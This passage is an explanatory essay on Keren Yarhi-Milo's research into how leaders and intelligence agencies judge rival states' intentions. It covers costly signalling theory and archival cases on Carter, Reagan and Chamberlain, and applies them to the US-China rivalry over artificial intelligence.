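# What Leaders and Intelligence Agencies Notice in the US-China AI Rivalry

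## Signals, intentions and two kinds of observer

Political leaders and intelligence agencies both try to work out what rival states plan to do, but research in international relations suggests that they rely on different evidence. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) compares the two groups in three cases: American assessments of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan administrations, and British assessments of Nazi Germany. Leaders relied mostly on personal impressions and what they already believed, while intelligence agencies relied mostly on counts of the adversary's weapons and forces. Yarhi-Milo calls this the selective attention thesis.

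The thesis bears on relations between the United States and China, whose governments distrust each other's long-term intentions. Yarhi-Milo opened her article with this distrust, citing a 2012 Brookings Institution report in which Kenneth Lieberthal and Wang Jisi described it as a central concern. She also noted that Chinese officials saw American policy as a ploy to hold back China's growth. Artificial intelligence has since become one of the main fields of the rivalry. Officials on each side have to judge what the other government intends to do with the systems its companies are building, and their conclusions will depend partly on which evidence they look at.

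### Capabilities and intentions

A state's capabilities are what it can do, and its intentions are what it plans to do about the existing international order. Yarhi-Milo sorts judgements about intentions into three kinds. An expansionist state is determined to extend its power beyond its borders. An opportunistic state would like a better position, and may have plans for seizing one, but holds back when it expects to lose too much by acting. A status quo state wants only to keep its relative position.

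A rival's military capabilities do not show what it intends, because the same forces suit several plans. A country that fears an attack buys tanks, and so does a country that is preparing one. Either way, the neighbours see tanks, feel less safe and buy their own, which scholars call the security dilemma. George Tenet, a former Director of Central Intelligence whom Yarhi-Milo quotes, said that intelligence is "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them". American intelligence, he said, knew roughly how many combat aircraft and warheads the Soviet Union had, and where, but found it harder to work out why Moscow wanted that many.

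The gap is probably wider with AI. A missile has an obvious military use, but a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that people can adapt to many tasks, might draft contracts for one customer and help plan military logistics for another. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that these models make it easy to turn civilian technology to military ends, which makes it hard to tell what another state intends by building them. An analyst who knew the exact number of chips in every Chinese data centre would still not know what the Chinese government planned to do with them.

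### Costly signals and cheap talk

Observers therefore look for signals. A signal is a statement or action from which an observer draws conclusions about a rival's plans, whether or not the rival meant to send it. A hostile state has good reason to look peaceful, so observers need a way to tell which signals to believe, and the usual one comes from economics.

The seller of a used car knows whether it is any good, but the buyer does not. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, and the owners of good cars may refuse to sell at that price. Sellers cannot solve this by saying the car runs beautifully, because the owner of a bad car would say the same thing. A warranty does help, and Stanford News uses it as the example in *Stanford’s Spence wins Nobel for economics*, its report on Michael Spence, the economist who worked out the theory of such signals.

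Suppose that a warranty will cost the owner of a good car $200 in repairs, on average, and the owner of a bad one $2,000, and that buyers will pay $1,000 more for a car that comes with it. The owner of the good car gains $800 by offering the warranty. The owner of the bad car would lose $1,000, and so does not offer it. The signal works as long as

*cost to the honest sender < gain from being believed < cost to the dishonest sender.*

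If the bad car's repairs cost only $600, both owners would offer warranties and the buyer would learn nothing from them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) credits Spence with the insight that signalling can succeed only when its cost differs enough between senders.

In international politics, a costly signal is an action that uses up resources or limits later choices, so that a state with different intentions would be less likely to take it. One example is the destruction of missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). A history on the Federation of American Scientists website lists 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American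 ones, and reports that American inspectors watched each elimination at the Soviet sites. A Soviet leader who was planning a war in Europe could still have announced peaceful plans, but would have been much more reluctant to destroy the missiles.

The announcement would have been cheap talk, a statement that a friendly or a hostile state could make equally well and without sacrifice. Economists think such talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes an employer deciding whether to give a demanding job to an applicant, Sally, without knowing her ability. If a less able Sally would be miserable in the job, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If the job pays better and nobody can easily check her work, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the employer learns nothing from the claim. States that suspect each other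 of planning harm are usually in the second situation. When both want the same thing, such as avoiding an accidental war, they may be closer to the first.

Senders can pay for a signal in several ways. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished sinking costs, where a state pays at once (mobilising troops, for instance), from tying hands, where a leader makes a commitment that will be politically painful to break. The pain that comes from the public's reaction is what political scientists call an audience cost. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added installment costs, which a state commits itself to paying in future, as when it has to maintain a nuclear base abroad, and reducible costs, which it pays at the start and can recover if it keeps its word. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has found AI examples for all four:

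- a public commitment to test AI models (tying hands);
- large investments in testing facilities (sunk costs);
- continuing to account for the use of AI chips in data centres (installment costs);
- investing in models whose workings people can interpret more easily (reducible costs).

It is doubtful that such measures would reassure a worried rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a future in which only the United States has AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival. An aggressive government could gain so much by deceiving a rival until that day that it would willingly make any ordinary sacrifice to appear restrained, so making one would not show that a government was sincere. Patell and Guest add that a president may sincerely promise restraint, but the promise may mean little under the next president, or under the same one once overwhelming power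 is within reach. They are less pessimistic about realistic cases, where a rival is unsure whether such an advantage is possible or whether Washington would abuse it. Such a rival may need only modest reassurance to hold back from a preventive attack.

### Three theses about what observers notice

All this concerns what a sensible observer ought to believe. Yarhi-Milo asked what observers do believe, and she tested three answers.

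According to the behavior thesis, observers infer intentions from costly actions other than arming. Yarhi-Milo looks at three kinds: joining or leaving binding international institutions, intervening in weaker states or withdrawing from them, and signing arms control agreements.

According to the capabilities thesis, observers infer an adversary's intentions from changes in its military power. John Mearsheimer's theory of offensive realism supports this view, arguing that states have no higher authority to protect them and must assume the worst, so a rival's power is the best guide to how aggressive it will be. The thesis also draws on the logic of costly signals, since a state gives something up when it spends heavily on weapons or scraps them. Observers should also consider the military balance, and take it as clear evidence of hostility when a rival that is already stronger keeps arming.

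Unlike the other two, the selective attention thesis predicts that the answer depends on whether the observer is a leader or an intelligence agency.

| Thesis | Indicators observers use | When their assessments change | How they explain their assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Costly actions other than arming | When the adversary takes such an action | By pointing to the action |
| Capabilities | Size of the adversary's forces, and the trend | When those forces grow or shrink | By pointing to the numbers |
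| Selective attention: leaders | Vivid information, and whatever they personally find credible | After vivid information, or a sign that fits their own theories | By citing impressions and signs they trust |
| Selective attention: agencies | Whatever they have most expertise in, usually military forces | When their reading of those forces changes, or their expertise does | By citing the evidence they know best |

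When a single event fits two theses, their predictions about timing and explanation make it possible to tell them apart. An arms control treaty, for example, is both an action and a cut in weapons. If the behavior thesis is right, opinions should shift when the rival signs, and officials should mention the signing. If the capabilities thesis is right, opinions should shift only as the weapons are eliminated, and officials should mention the reduction. The INF Treaty was signed in December 1987, and the cuts took until 1991. Yarhi-Milo accepts that the test can fail to separate the theses, because an official who changes their mind at the signing because they expect the cuts to follow is evidence for both.

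In the archives, she found strong support for the selective attention thesis and mixed support for the other two. Her later book added a fourth thesis to the comparison. Its theory chapter, *Theories of Intentions and the Problem of Attention*, describes this as the idea that observers look to an adversary's military doctrine to judge its intentions.

None of this shows that leaders or agencies judge correctly. Scholars disagree about whether anyone can read a great power's intentions with confidence. Sebastian Rosato had called such intentions inscrutable, and Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) debated the point with him in *Correspondence*. Yarhi-Milo left accuracy out of her study because measuring it would require knowing what Hitler and the Soviet leaders really planned.

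### How leaders decide what to believe

Yarhi-Milo calls her account of leaders the subjective credibility hypothesis. It has three parts.

Leaders' prior expectations affect how they interpret a rival's concessions. A leader who distrusts a rival will tend to explain away even a concession that requires real sacrifice, as a trick or a result of the rival's economic troubles. A leader with a milder view is more likely to take the same concession as a sign of good will. Yarhi-Milo claims only that knowing leaders' starting views lets her predict which leaders will change their minds more readily than others, not when any of them will.

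Leaders' own theories also affect which events they treat as signals. Some people believe in diversionary war, the idea that governments pick fights abroad to distract from trouble at home. A leader who believes this will watch a rival's street protests for signs of coming aggression, while a colleague who rejects the theory will not. The same split could arise over AI. An official who thinks computing power decides which country dominates would find a new Chinese data centre alarming, while another official would see a company serving its customers.

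The remaining part is vividness. Information is vivid when it is concrete, personal, emotionally involving or close at hand. The most important example in Yarhi-Milo's article is the impression a leader forms when meeting the other side's leader. People remember such impressions easily and give them extra weight, following what the psychologists Eugene Borgida and Richard Nisbett called an "eyewitness" principle. A table of missile numbers may influence them less, even if it is far more reliable.

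This claim is stronger than the familiar one that people interpret news in light of their beliefs. In Bayesian models, the standard account of rational learning, observers start from different estimates and revise them as evidence arrives, so a hawk and a dove can both be rational and still disagree for a long time. But evidence against a belief should always weaken it at least slightly, and two people who start from the same estimate, equally unsure of it, should react to a costly signal in the same way. Yarhi-Milo argues that some leaders do not revise their beliefs at all, even after costly signals, and that others revise theirs after costless ones.

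The hypothesis is difficult to disprove because it gives a leader three different reasons to find something credible, and after the event one of them will usually fit. A fair test therefore requires the leader's own recorded reasoning to show that the proposed reason influenced the judgment, and such evidence is hard to find outside an archive.

Yarhi-Milo does not claim that rhetoric easily sways leaders. Most rhetoric is neither personal nor vivid, and a leader who distrusts the speaker will discount it. Costly actions can also be vivid, and she found that some of the sharpest changes of mind came when they were. The book's concluding chapter, *Summary and Implications*, lists personal impressions, leaders' own theories and their existing stance towards the adversary as the factors that matter. In *Q&A*, which was for a general audience, she told Debenedetti (2016) that leaders go by their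 intuition and that "sometimes that has more of an effect than intelligence reports".

Yarhi-Milo's 2013 article excludes public statements that create audience costs, because scholars usually think these matter in crises and she was studying judgements about long-term plans. Her results therefore offer little evidence about how a leader would interpret a rival's public pledge if breaking it would embarrass the rival at home. This gap matters for AI because public commitments are among the easiest signals for a government to send.

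### How agencies decide what to believe

The half of the thesis that covers agencies is called the organizational expertise hypothesis. Intelligence agencies put most of their effort into tracking an adversary's military inventory, for practical reasons. Forces sit in known garrisons, have to exercise from time to time, and are usually too numerous to hide. Analysts can count them, compare this year's count with last year's, and give a president figures that look scientific.

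Governments also ask their agencies what an adversary intends. Agencies have no straightforward way to find out, so analysts rely on what they know about the adversary's military forces. If those forces are growing, they expect the adversary to become more assertive. Yarhi-Milo compares these analysts to Isaiah Berlin's hedgehog, who knows one big thing and applies it to every new case. She also found some circular reasoning in American estimates of the Soviet Union. Analysts assumed certain intentions to project future Soviet forces, then inferred Soviet intentions from those projections.

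This hypothesis and the capabilities thesis predict nearly the same behaviour from agencies but explain it differently. If the capabilities thesis were right that counting weapons is simply the sensible way to judge a rival, presidents and prime ministers would do it too. In Yarhi-Milo's cases they mostly did not, which is consistent with this hypothesis's view that the habit grows out of an agency's work. The hypothesis does not predict that agencies will agree with each other or be alarmist. Two agencies can both reason from missile numbers and reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about the numbers.

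On this account, intelligence agencies rely on whatever they know best, which "in most cases" has meant military forces but need not always. For AI, it is hard to say what that will be. Analysts can try to count chips and data centres, but it is harder to observe from outside how capable a model is or how widely an army uses it. An agency with long experience of military hardware might judge Chinese AI mainly by the drones that use it, while one that has spent years on export controls might judge it by chips.

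### The question for AI

All the observers Yarhi-Milo studied were British or American because, she says, records from non-democracies are too thin to show how officials there reasoned. Her cases therefore provide no direct evidence about how China's leaders or intelligence services think, so applying her thesis to the present rivalry takes some care.

Much of the relevant activity also takes place in companies, whose executives may not think they are signalling anything to a foreign government, but observers can still draw conclusions from it. Patell and Guest quote a finding by Xiao (2025) about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed human players at the board game Go. Xiao found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. CSET warns more generally that officials may misread signals about AI when they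 lack the background to assess the technology.

If leaders and intelligence agencies pay attention to different things, it matters who in Washington and Beijing sees which evidence about the other side. An American president might hear about a Chinese model release from a chief executive over dinner, while an analyst might see a table of its test scores. A Chinese leader might learn about an American export control from a written report or from an angry conversation with the head of a chip company.

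## Archival evidence from three governments

Yarhi-Milo drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and on interviews with former policymakers and intelligence officials. She wanted to know what evidence people had used to judge a rival's plans, and officials are most likely to reveal that in papers they wrote for each other at the time. Her sources include a national security adviser's weekly reports to the president, the minutes of British Cabinet meetings, and letters from a prime minister to his sisters.

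### How the study worked

She studied the president or prime minister and a few senior advisers. For the intelligence agencies, she used documents that gave their joint view. In the United States these were the National Intelligence Estimates, the intelligence community's most authoritative reports, and she analysed only the parts about intentions. In Britain she used the reports of the Chiefs of Staff, which combined the work of the three armed services' intelligence branches.

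She then checked the timing of changes in officials' opinions. If Soviet forces grew for years and an official's opinion of Moscow stayed the same, that counted against the capabilities thesis. She also read what evidence officials gave for their opinions, a method political scientists call process tracing, which guards against mistaking a coincidence for a cause. In both tests, she compared leaders with agencies.

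In two of the cases, a rival theory should have worked especially well. The capabilities thesis should have fit the German case, because Germany's armed forces were far weaker than Britain's in the early 1930s but expanded so quickly that within a few years the balance tipped in Germany's favour. If observers ever judge intentions by counting weapons, they should have done so then. The behavior thesis should have fit the end of the Cold War, because the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made a series of major sacrifices to reassure the West. A theory that explains little under such favourable conditions will probably explain even less elsewhere.

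### Carter and the collapse of détente

Jimmy Carter became president in 1977 with high hopes for détente, the relaxation of tension between the superpowers. By his last year in office, détente had collapsed. He had increased the defence budget, withdrawn the SALT II arms control treaty from Senate consideration and warned other powers not to interfere with American interests in the Middle East.

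Soviet forces grew throughout Carter's term. American officials calculated that by 1980 or 1981 the Soviet Union could destroy about four-fifths of America's Minuteman missile silos, and in mid-1979 the National Security Council warned that the nuclear balance was deteriorating faster than it had expected two years earlier. The Soviet Union was involved in 26 conflicts between 1975 and 1980, mostly covertly or at a low level, but it intervened directly in Ethiopia in 1978 and invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. In June 1979 it also signed SALT II, which would have limited each side to 2,250 missiles and bombers.

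Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was the first of the president's senior officials to change his mind about Moscow. He had arrived more suspicious of the Soviets than his colleagues were, but still hoped they would cooperate. In January 1978 he told Carter that the Soviets were exploiting turmoil in Africa, either by design or because they had seen an opening. In February he sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant, and left out military forces. By early 1979 he was sure that Moscow was following an expansionist "grand design". He occasionally wrote about the arms buildup, but would not draw a conclusion from it. In one report he warned that Soviet programmes were going beyond the needs of deterrence, then added that "we do not know why the Soviets are doing this".

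Secretary of State Cyrus Vance watched the same events and never changed his mind. He thought the Soviets in Africa were chasing targets of opportunity, within the bounds of acceptable competition. He considered the invasion of Afghanistan an aberration with a mainly defensive motive, and he still defended this view long after he left office.

Carter wavered between the two men. In the autumn of 1979 Washington panicked over reports of a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba, until officials realised that it had been there since 1962. Brzezinski saw the brigade as further evidence of expansionism, but Carter was unpersuaded. In January 1980 Carter said in a television interview that the invasion of Afghanistan had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more dramatically than anything else since he took office.

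An invasion is one of the costliest signals a state can send, so the behavior thesis deserves some credit here. But Carter also took it personally. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna six months earlier, and had proudly told Congress that they now had a better sense of each other "as leaders and as men". When Brezhnev claimed that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, Carter took this as an insult to his intelligence and wrote in his diary that the Soviets "were not to be trusted". Yarhi-Milo thinks this sense of betrayal helps to explain why the invasion affected him so strongly. It is hard to say how much, since a full-scale invasion would have alarmed most presidents, including ones who had never met Brezhnev. Vance's reaction is harder to reconcile with the behavior thesis, because he saw the same invasion and drew no new conclusions from it.

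The agencies also disagreed with each other. The CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the Soviets were opportunistic, while the Defense Intelligence Agency and the military services' intelligence branches thought they were expansionist. Yet they all based their arguments on Soviet military strength. In a 1978 estimate, analysts expected Moscow to stay assertive as long as it believed the West was getting weaker and its own power was growing. Stansfield Turner, the Director of Central Intelligence, predicted in 1979 that as Soviet superiority increased over the next three to five years, Moscow would probably try to get as much political advantage from it as possible. The 1980 estimate repeated the argument. Agencies expected aggression if they thought the Soviet Union was very confident in its power, and moderation if they thought it was weaker.

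Analysts hardly ever cited the actions that preoccupied the White House. One 1978 estimate referred to Soviet conduct over SALT and détente, but Yarhi-Milo found few other examples.

### Reagan and Gorbachev

Ronald Reagan began his second term in 1985 believing that the Soviet Union was expansionist. Three and a half years later, after a summit in Moscow, he said that his description of it as an "evil empire" belonged to "another time, another era".

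Gorbachev's proposals in 1985 and 1986 required little sacrifice, but his later actions required much more. In 1987 he accepted the INF Treaty, under which the Soviet Union made larger cuts than the United States. In February 1988 he announced that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan, and that year he began restructuring the Soviet political system.

Meanwhile, American defence officials believed that Soviet military power was still growing and that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, was ahead of NATO in almost every category of forces. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced large unilateral cuts to Soviet conventional forces in Eastern Europe, but the officials did not revise their view of the balance until late 1989, once the cuts had begun. Someone who judged Moscow by its weapons would therefore have had no reason to relax while Reagan was president.

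Reagan relaxed anyway, but gradually. In December 1985, a month after first meeting Gorbachev, he said the new leader remained dedicated to traditional Soviet goals. In 1986 he still had "no illusions about the Soviets". He and his secretary of state, George Shultz, began to reconsider during 1987, and Gorbachev's acceptance of the American proposal on missiles was a major reason. Two developments in 1988 then persuaded them. The Soviet Union began withdrawing from Afghanistan, which Shultz believed would break its principle of never letting go of a country it controlled. Gorbachev also proposed domestic reforms to a Communist Party conference, including competitive elections, term limits and an independent judiciary.

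So far this is roughly what the behavior thesis predicts. But Reagan also kept citing Gorbachev the man. They held long private conversations at four summits, and Reagan wrote that the chemistry between them produced "something very close to a friendship". Gorbachev's favours also impressed him. Reagan had privately given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and by late 1987 some of them were receiving exit permits. A superpower gives up very little by letting a few people emigrate, but Reagan counted the permits among the "real deeds" he was seeing from Moscow. Shultz came to rely on personal trust as well. In September 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told him privately that Soviet troops would be out of Afghanistan within a year. Shultz believed him, five months before Gorbachev said anything in public.

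Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defence until late 1987, believed none of it. He wrote in 1990 that Gorbachev had given Reagan exactly the missile treaty he wanted, and that neither this nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had abandoned its "long-term aggressive designs". Yarhi-Milo considers several explanations. Weinberger may have ignored whatever contradicted his beliefs, which were already more hawkish than those of his colleagues. He also spent less time with Soviet leaders. And what mattered to him was whether Gorbachev was still a communist. In a 2002 interview he insisted that Gorbachev was. Any of these explanations would fit the subjective credibility hypothesis, so Weinberger's case supports the hypothesis but doesn't show which part of it accounts for his views. There is also less evidence about him than about Reagan, because his private papers were still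 classified and Yarhi-Milo had to rely on his memoirs and interviews.

The agencies were slower than Reagan to change their view of Gorbachev. From 1985 to 1987 they concluded that Gorbachev wanted a pause in the rivalry to protect Soviet influence and relative military power. The Soviet economy was in trouble, and the agencies thought Moscow could see that the balance of forces would soon turn against it. Analysts therefore treated his arms control offers as propaganda, or as a way to slow American weapons programmes, particularly Reagan's missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative. In late 1987 they still described his friendliness towards the West as deceptive. They did not revise their estimates of Soviet objectives until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan and Shultz, and even then only partly. Five days after the fall of the Berlin Wall, they published an estimate that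 still portrayed the Warsaw Pact's intentions as hostile and raised the possibility of an unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

Some of this pessimism came from overestimating Soviet strategic forces and defence spending in the 1980s. The agencies inferred hostility from strength, so they overstated the hostility too. In April 1986 Douglas MacEachin, one of the CIA's senior Soviet analysts, wrote a memo on the force projections, which his colleagues increasingly worried were inflated.

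Reagan paid little attention to the estimates in any case. Shultz clashed repeatedly with Robert Gates, a senior CIA official and later its director, and said afterwards that he had little confidence in the intelligence community's reports on the Soviet Union. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, told Yarhi-Milo that Reagan and Shultz were experienced politicians and that their own encounters "meant much more" to them. In her interview with Debenedetti, Yarhi-Milo gave Reagan as her example of a leader who disregarded intelligence.

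### Chamberlain's government and Nazi Germany

The British case follows the same pattern but predates nuclear weapons and the Cold War. Germany left the League of Nations in 1933, announced conscription in March 1935 and sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936. It annexed Austria in March 1938, obtained the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia that autumn and invaded what was left of the country in March 1939.

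Robert Vansittart, the most senior civil servant at the Foreign Office, was among the first to be alarmed. By mid-1934, without waiting for an invasion, he had decided that Hitler was determined to overturn the order in Eastern Europe soon. Much of his evidence would count as cheap talk: Hitler's writings, German broadcasts, and the "daily stream of German oration". He urged his colleagues to listen to what the Germans were saying. He also pointed to Germany's past actions and to Hitler's militarisation of German society.

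Germany's remilitarization of the Rhineland convinced Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, that Germany would not respect its treaties. Neville Chamberlain, then also in the Cabinet, saw no wider plan in it. He became prime minister in 1937 and did not change his mind when Germany annexed Austria. He reasoned that seizing all of Czechoslovakia would contradict Hitler's policy of uniting Germans and excluding other nationalities.

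Nevile Henderson, Britain's ambassador in Berlin, encouraged him. In July 1937 Henderson wrote that he would not believe Germany had aggressive intentions towards Britain unless it went back on the 1935 agreement limiting the size of its navy. If it did, he would be quite certain, but until then Britain had to trust Germany. By that standard, the annexation of Austria was not relevant evidence.

Chamberlain met Hitler three times during the Sudetenland crisis of September 1938. He wrote to his sister that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face, but had the impression of "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". He told ministers that he had gained some personal influence over Hitler, and that the crucial question was whether Hitler was telling the truth when he said he wanted racial unity and not the domination of Europe. Some of his colleagues thought Hitler's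 record of broken promises was a better guide. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, told the Cabinet that Hitler was dictating terms as if he had already won a war. Chamberlain told Halifax that his change of view was "a horrible blow to me".

Over the following winter, secret reports arrived that Hitler was thinking of attacking the West. Halifax found them impossible to ignore because so many pointed the same way. Chamberlain doubted them, preferring Henderson's assurances that Hitler was not planning any adventures. On 9 March 1939, six days before German troops entered Prague, Henderson was still writing that Hitler was as likely to keep his word as any other foreign statesman.

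That finally changed Chamberlain's mind. He told the Cabinet on 18 March that nobody could rely on any assurance from the Nazi leaders, and in a letter to his sister he ruled out any further dealings with Hitler, who had "thrown all of his assurances to the wind". The invasion was a costly action. It was also, as Halifax pointed out, the first time Germany had used such methods to dominate non-Germans, which contradicted the theory Chamberlain had relied on a year earlier. But when Chamberlain explained why he had changed his mind, he repeatedly mentioned the broken promises.

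In 1934 the Chiefs of Staff judged Germany weaker than Britain. They thought it eventually wanted to change the order in Eastern Europe but would not risk a war with Britain while the balance was unfavourable. They became more worried in the autumn of 1936, when they realised that Germany was aiming for superiority and not only parity. Their planners wrote in a review that year that the danger of conflict increases as "Germany's rearmament progresses".

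Their forecasts changed with the figures. Late in 1937 they thought German generals were unlikely to consider their army strong enough for a land offensive before 1939–40. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. That November the military attaché in Berlin reported that Germany would probably go to war in the autumn of 1939, because its forces would be at their most efficient by then. The war began in September 1939, very close to the attaché's date, but like the others, he had answered a question about Hitler's plans by estimating when the German army would be ready.

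### How the theses fared

People in the same government, looking at the same rival, changed their minds months or years apart.

| Observer | When their view changed | Evidence they cited most |
|---|---|---|
| Brzezinski | During 1978 | Soviet behaviour and statements |
| Carter | After the invasion of Afghanistan, December 1979 | The invasion, and Brezhnev's breach of trust |
| Vance | Never | The mixed record of Soviet behaviour |
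| US agencies, 1977–80 | No sharp turn; opinions followed each agency's view of Soviet strength | Soviet forces and the military balance |
| Reagan and Shultz | Gradually, from 1987 to mid-1988 | Gorbachev's concessions and reforms, and impressions from meetings |
| Weinberger | Never | Gorbachev's commitment to communism |
| US agencies, 1985–89 | Mid-1989, and only partly | Soviet forces and economic weakness |
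| Vansittart | By mid-1934 | Hitler's words, and German actions |
| Halifax | Between September 1938 and March 1939 | Hitler's demands, secret reports, the invasion of Czechoslovakia |
| Chamberlain | March 1939 | Hitler's assurances, then the breaking of them |
| British Chiefs of Staff | From autumn 1936 | The size and readiness of German forces |

The capabilities thesis explained leaders' judgments poorly, even in Britain, where it should have fit well. German rearmament made ministers ask what Hitler wanted and limited what they could do about him, but they did not use it as their main evidence of his intentions. Reagan flatly rejected the idea that arms reveal intentions. One of his favourite sayings was that nations arm because they mistrust each other, and not the other way round.

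The behavior thesis did better, with what Yarhi-Milo calls moderate support in both American cases. Many leaders reacted to costly actions, but they often disagreed about which ones were informative, and several gave equal or greater weight to private promises and impressions. Gorbachev's concessions did not convince Weinberger, and the agencies explained them away, although they should have settled the matter for everyone in Washington. Yarhi-Milo sees this as a reason to make the theory more precise, since scholars of costly signals seldom say what an observer should conclude from each one, or which to believe when several conflict.

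Her own thesis did best overall. The book version, *Knowing the Adversary* (Yarhi-Milo, 2014), covers the same three cases at greater length. Its concluding chapter, *Summary and Implications*, reports that her thesis also outperformed the military doctrine thesis.

The findings about agencies are less secure than those about leaders. Analysts in both countries cited military forces far more than anything else, but the capabilities thesis predicts that as well. The leaders' different habits count against that thesis, but the agencies may just have been doing the job they were given. This is quite likely in Britain, where the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence. The Chiefs of Staff therefore rarely discussed German intentions at all, and Yarhi-Milo accepts that this prevents any definite conclusion about why they reasoned as they did. The American government, by contrast,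 explicitly asked its agencies to assess Soviet intentions. Still, most of their estimates on the Soviet Union were about its weapons, and analysts writing such estimates would naturally focus on weapons.

She has a firmer answer to the suspicion that officials were just speaking for their departments, with Pentagon officials sounding hawkish and State Department officials mild. Vance and Weinberger both defended their assessments long after leaving office. In Britain, Foreign Office diplomats were more alarmed about Germany than the military chiefs were.

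### Whether personal meetings changed minds

The book won the Mershon Center's Furniss Book Award and shared a prize from the International Studies Association's diplomatic studies section. Its publisher, Princeton University Press, quotes praise for Yarhi-Milo from several leading scholars, including Robert Jervis, Charles Glaser and Mark Haas, who found the book "convincing in its conclusions" in *Political Science Quarterly*. A publisher would not quote objections. The most important doubt arises from the book's own cases, and it concerns how much the meetings influenced leaders' judgments.

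Reagan is the example people usually cite, but the timing makes it harder to credit his friendship with Gorbachev for his change of mind. He met Gorbachev in November 1985 and again in October 1986, and after both summits he still thought Soviet aims were expansionist. His opinion shifted in 1987, when Gorbachev began to make real concessions. Someone who believed only in costly signals could explain the shift without the friendship. On that account, Reagan changed his mind because of what Gorbachev gave up, and then warmed to him or gave the friendship too much credit in his 1990 memoir.

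Reagan was already praising Gorbachev's sincerity in public in 1987 and 1988, so the memoir is not the only evidence. Yarhi-Milo argues that vivid impressions gave Reagan a context for interpreting the concessions, and that the impressions and concessions together changed his mind. Weinberger is a useful comparison because he knew about the same concessions, had much less contact with Soviet leaders, and was not reassured. But he had also started out more hawkish than Shultz and at least as hawkish as Reagan, and a single comparison between people who differ in several ways cannot show that the meetings made the difference. Reagan's temperament may also have mattered, since scholars have described him as unusually open to information that contradicted his beliefs and very confident in his ability to persuade.

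Chamberlain's meetings with Hitler seem mostly to have confirmed what he already believed. In March 1938, six months before they met, he thought Hitler's aims were limited, and he came home more convinced of it. Meetings may do most of their harm by strengthening existing beliefs in this way. Chamberlain now had what felt like first-hand evidence, and he used it to overrule colleagues who pointed to Hitler's record and, later, to doubt the secret reports that had convinced Halifax.

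The impression a meeting leaves also doesn't always last. Halifax spent three hours with Hitler in November 1937 and concluded that the Germans had "no policy of immediate adventure", but less than a year later he was one of the ministers arguing against Chamberlain. The archives therefore support the claim that leaders use personal impressions as evidence, and that some trust them more than their own agencies' reports. They offer much weaker support for the claim that meeting an adversary is enough to turn a hawk into a dove.

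Meetings also affected how much leaders and intelligence officers deferred to each other. Turner recalled that whenever he briefed Carter about Brezhnev, he had to remember that the president had met Brezhnev and he had not. If they disagreed about what Brezhnev would do next, Turner had to allow that Carter might understand Brezhnev better. Vansittart was blunter about the military's reports on Germany: "I know the Germans better."

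### Limits of the evidence

Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish who was right, so her results don't show whether to trust leaders or agencies. Chamberlain relied on intuition much as Reagan did, and Hitler was lying to him, so the Reagan case alone does not show that intuition works better than counting weapons. Yarhi-Milo told Debenedetti that judging intentions from personal encounters is "highly biased", though leaders also see such encounters as an opportunity.

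Carter, Reagan and Chamberlain all met the adversary's leader. This made their cases useful for testing whether impressions count, but the study cannot show what leaders rely on when they have never met their opponent. The joint estimates may also hide differences inside the intelligence community. An individual agency or a single trusted official might reason differently from the consensus and have more influence on a president, a possibility Yarhi-Milo suggests for further study. She found that British ministers used the Secret Intelligence Service's reports from human sources more than the Chiefs of Staff's papers, so the findings do not mean that leaders ignored intelligence altogether.

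Every observer in the study was American or British, and every adversary was a dictatorship. She did not systematically test how much the adversary's ideology mattered, although Reagan blamed Marxism-Leninism for Soviet aggression. Haas, who studied the same period, concluded that most American leaders did not believe Gorbachev was truly committed to liberalism until they saw him propose democratic institutions. An observer who cares about a rival's political system may react differently to a democracy, or to a dictatorship that is not reforming.

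Some Soviet evidence comes from a chapter by Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, on Soviet leaders and the KGB. *The Image of the Enemy*, a review in Reviews in History, describes the chapter, which is part of a book on how intelligence services have analysed their adversaries since 1945. The KGB generally took a harsh line on the United States, which it called the "Main Adversary", but Soviet leaders often dismissed this and relied on their personal impressions. Something similar happened in Washington under Reagan, which suggests that the habit is not peculiar to democracies. However, Garthoff concentrated on the Brezhnev years and did not apply Yarhi-Milo's two tests to the Soviet records.

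## Experiments on vividness, personal impressions and costly signals

The archives cannot show what Reagan would have thought of Gorbachev's concessions if the two men had never met. Experiments are better at answering such questions because researchers decide at random who sees which evidence. If the groups' answers then differ by too much to be chance, the evidence must have caused the difference. But the subjects are mostly students or members of the public, and they face few consequences if they are wrong.

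### Vivid and dull information

Much of the case for vividness comes from 1970s psychology. Yarhi-Milo takes her "eyewitness" principle from a 1977 article in which Borgida and Nisbett studied how students choose courses. Their subjects were University of Michigan students, many of whom planned to major in psychology. Some read the average ratings earlier students had given each course. Others heard a few of those students talk about the courses in person. The talks influenced the subjects' choices much more than the averages did, even though the averages drew on far more people's experience.

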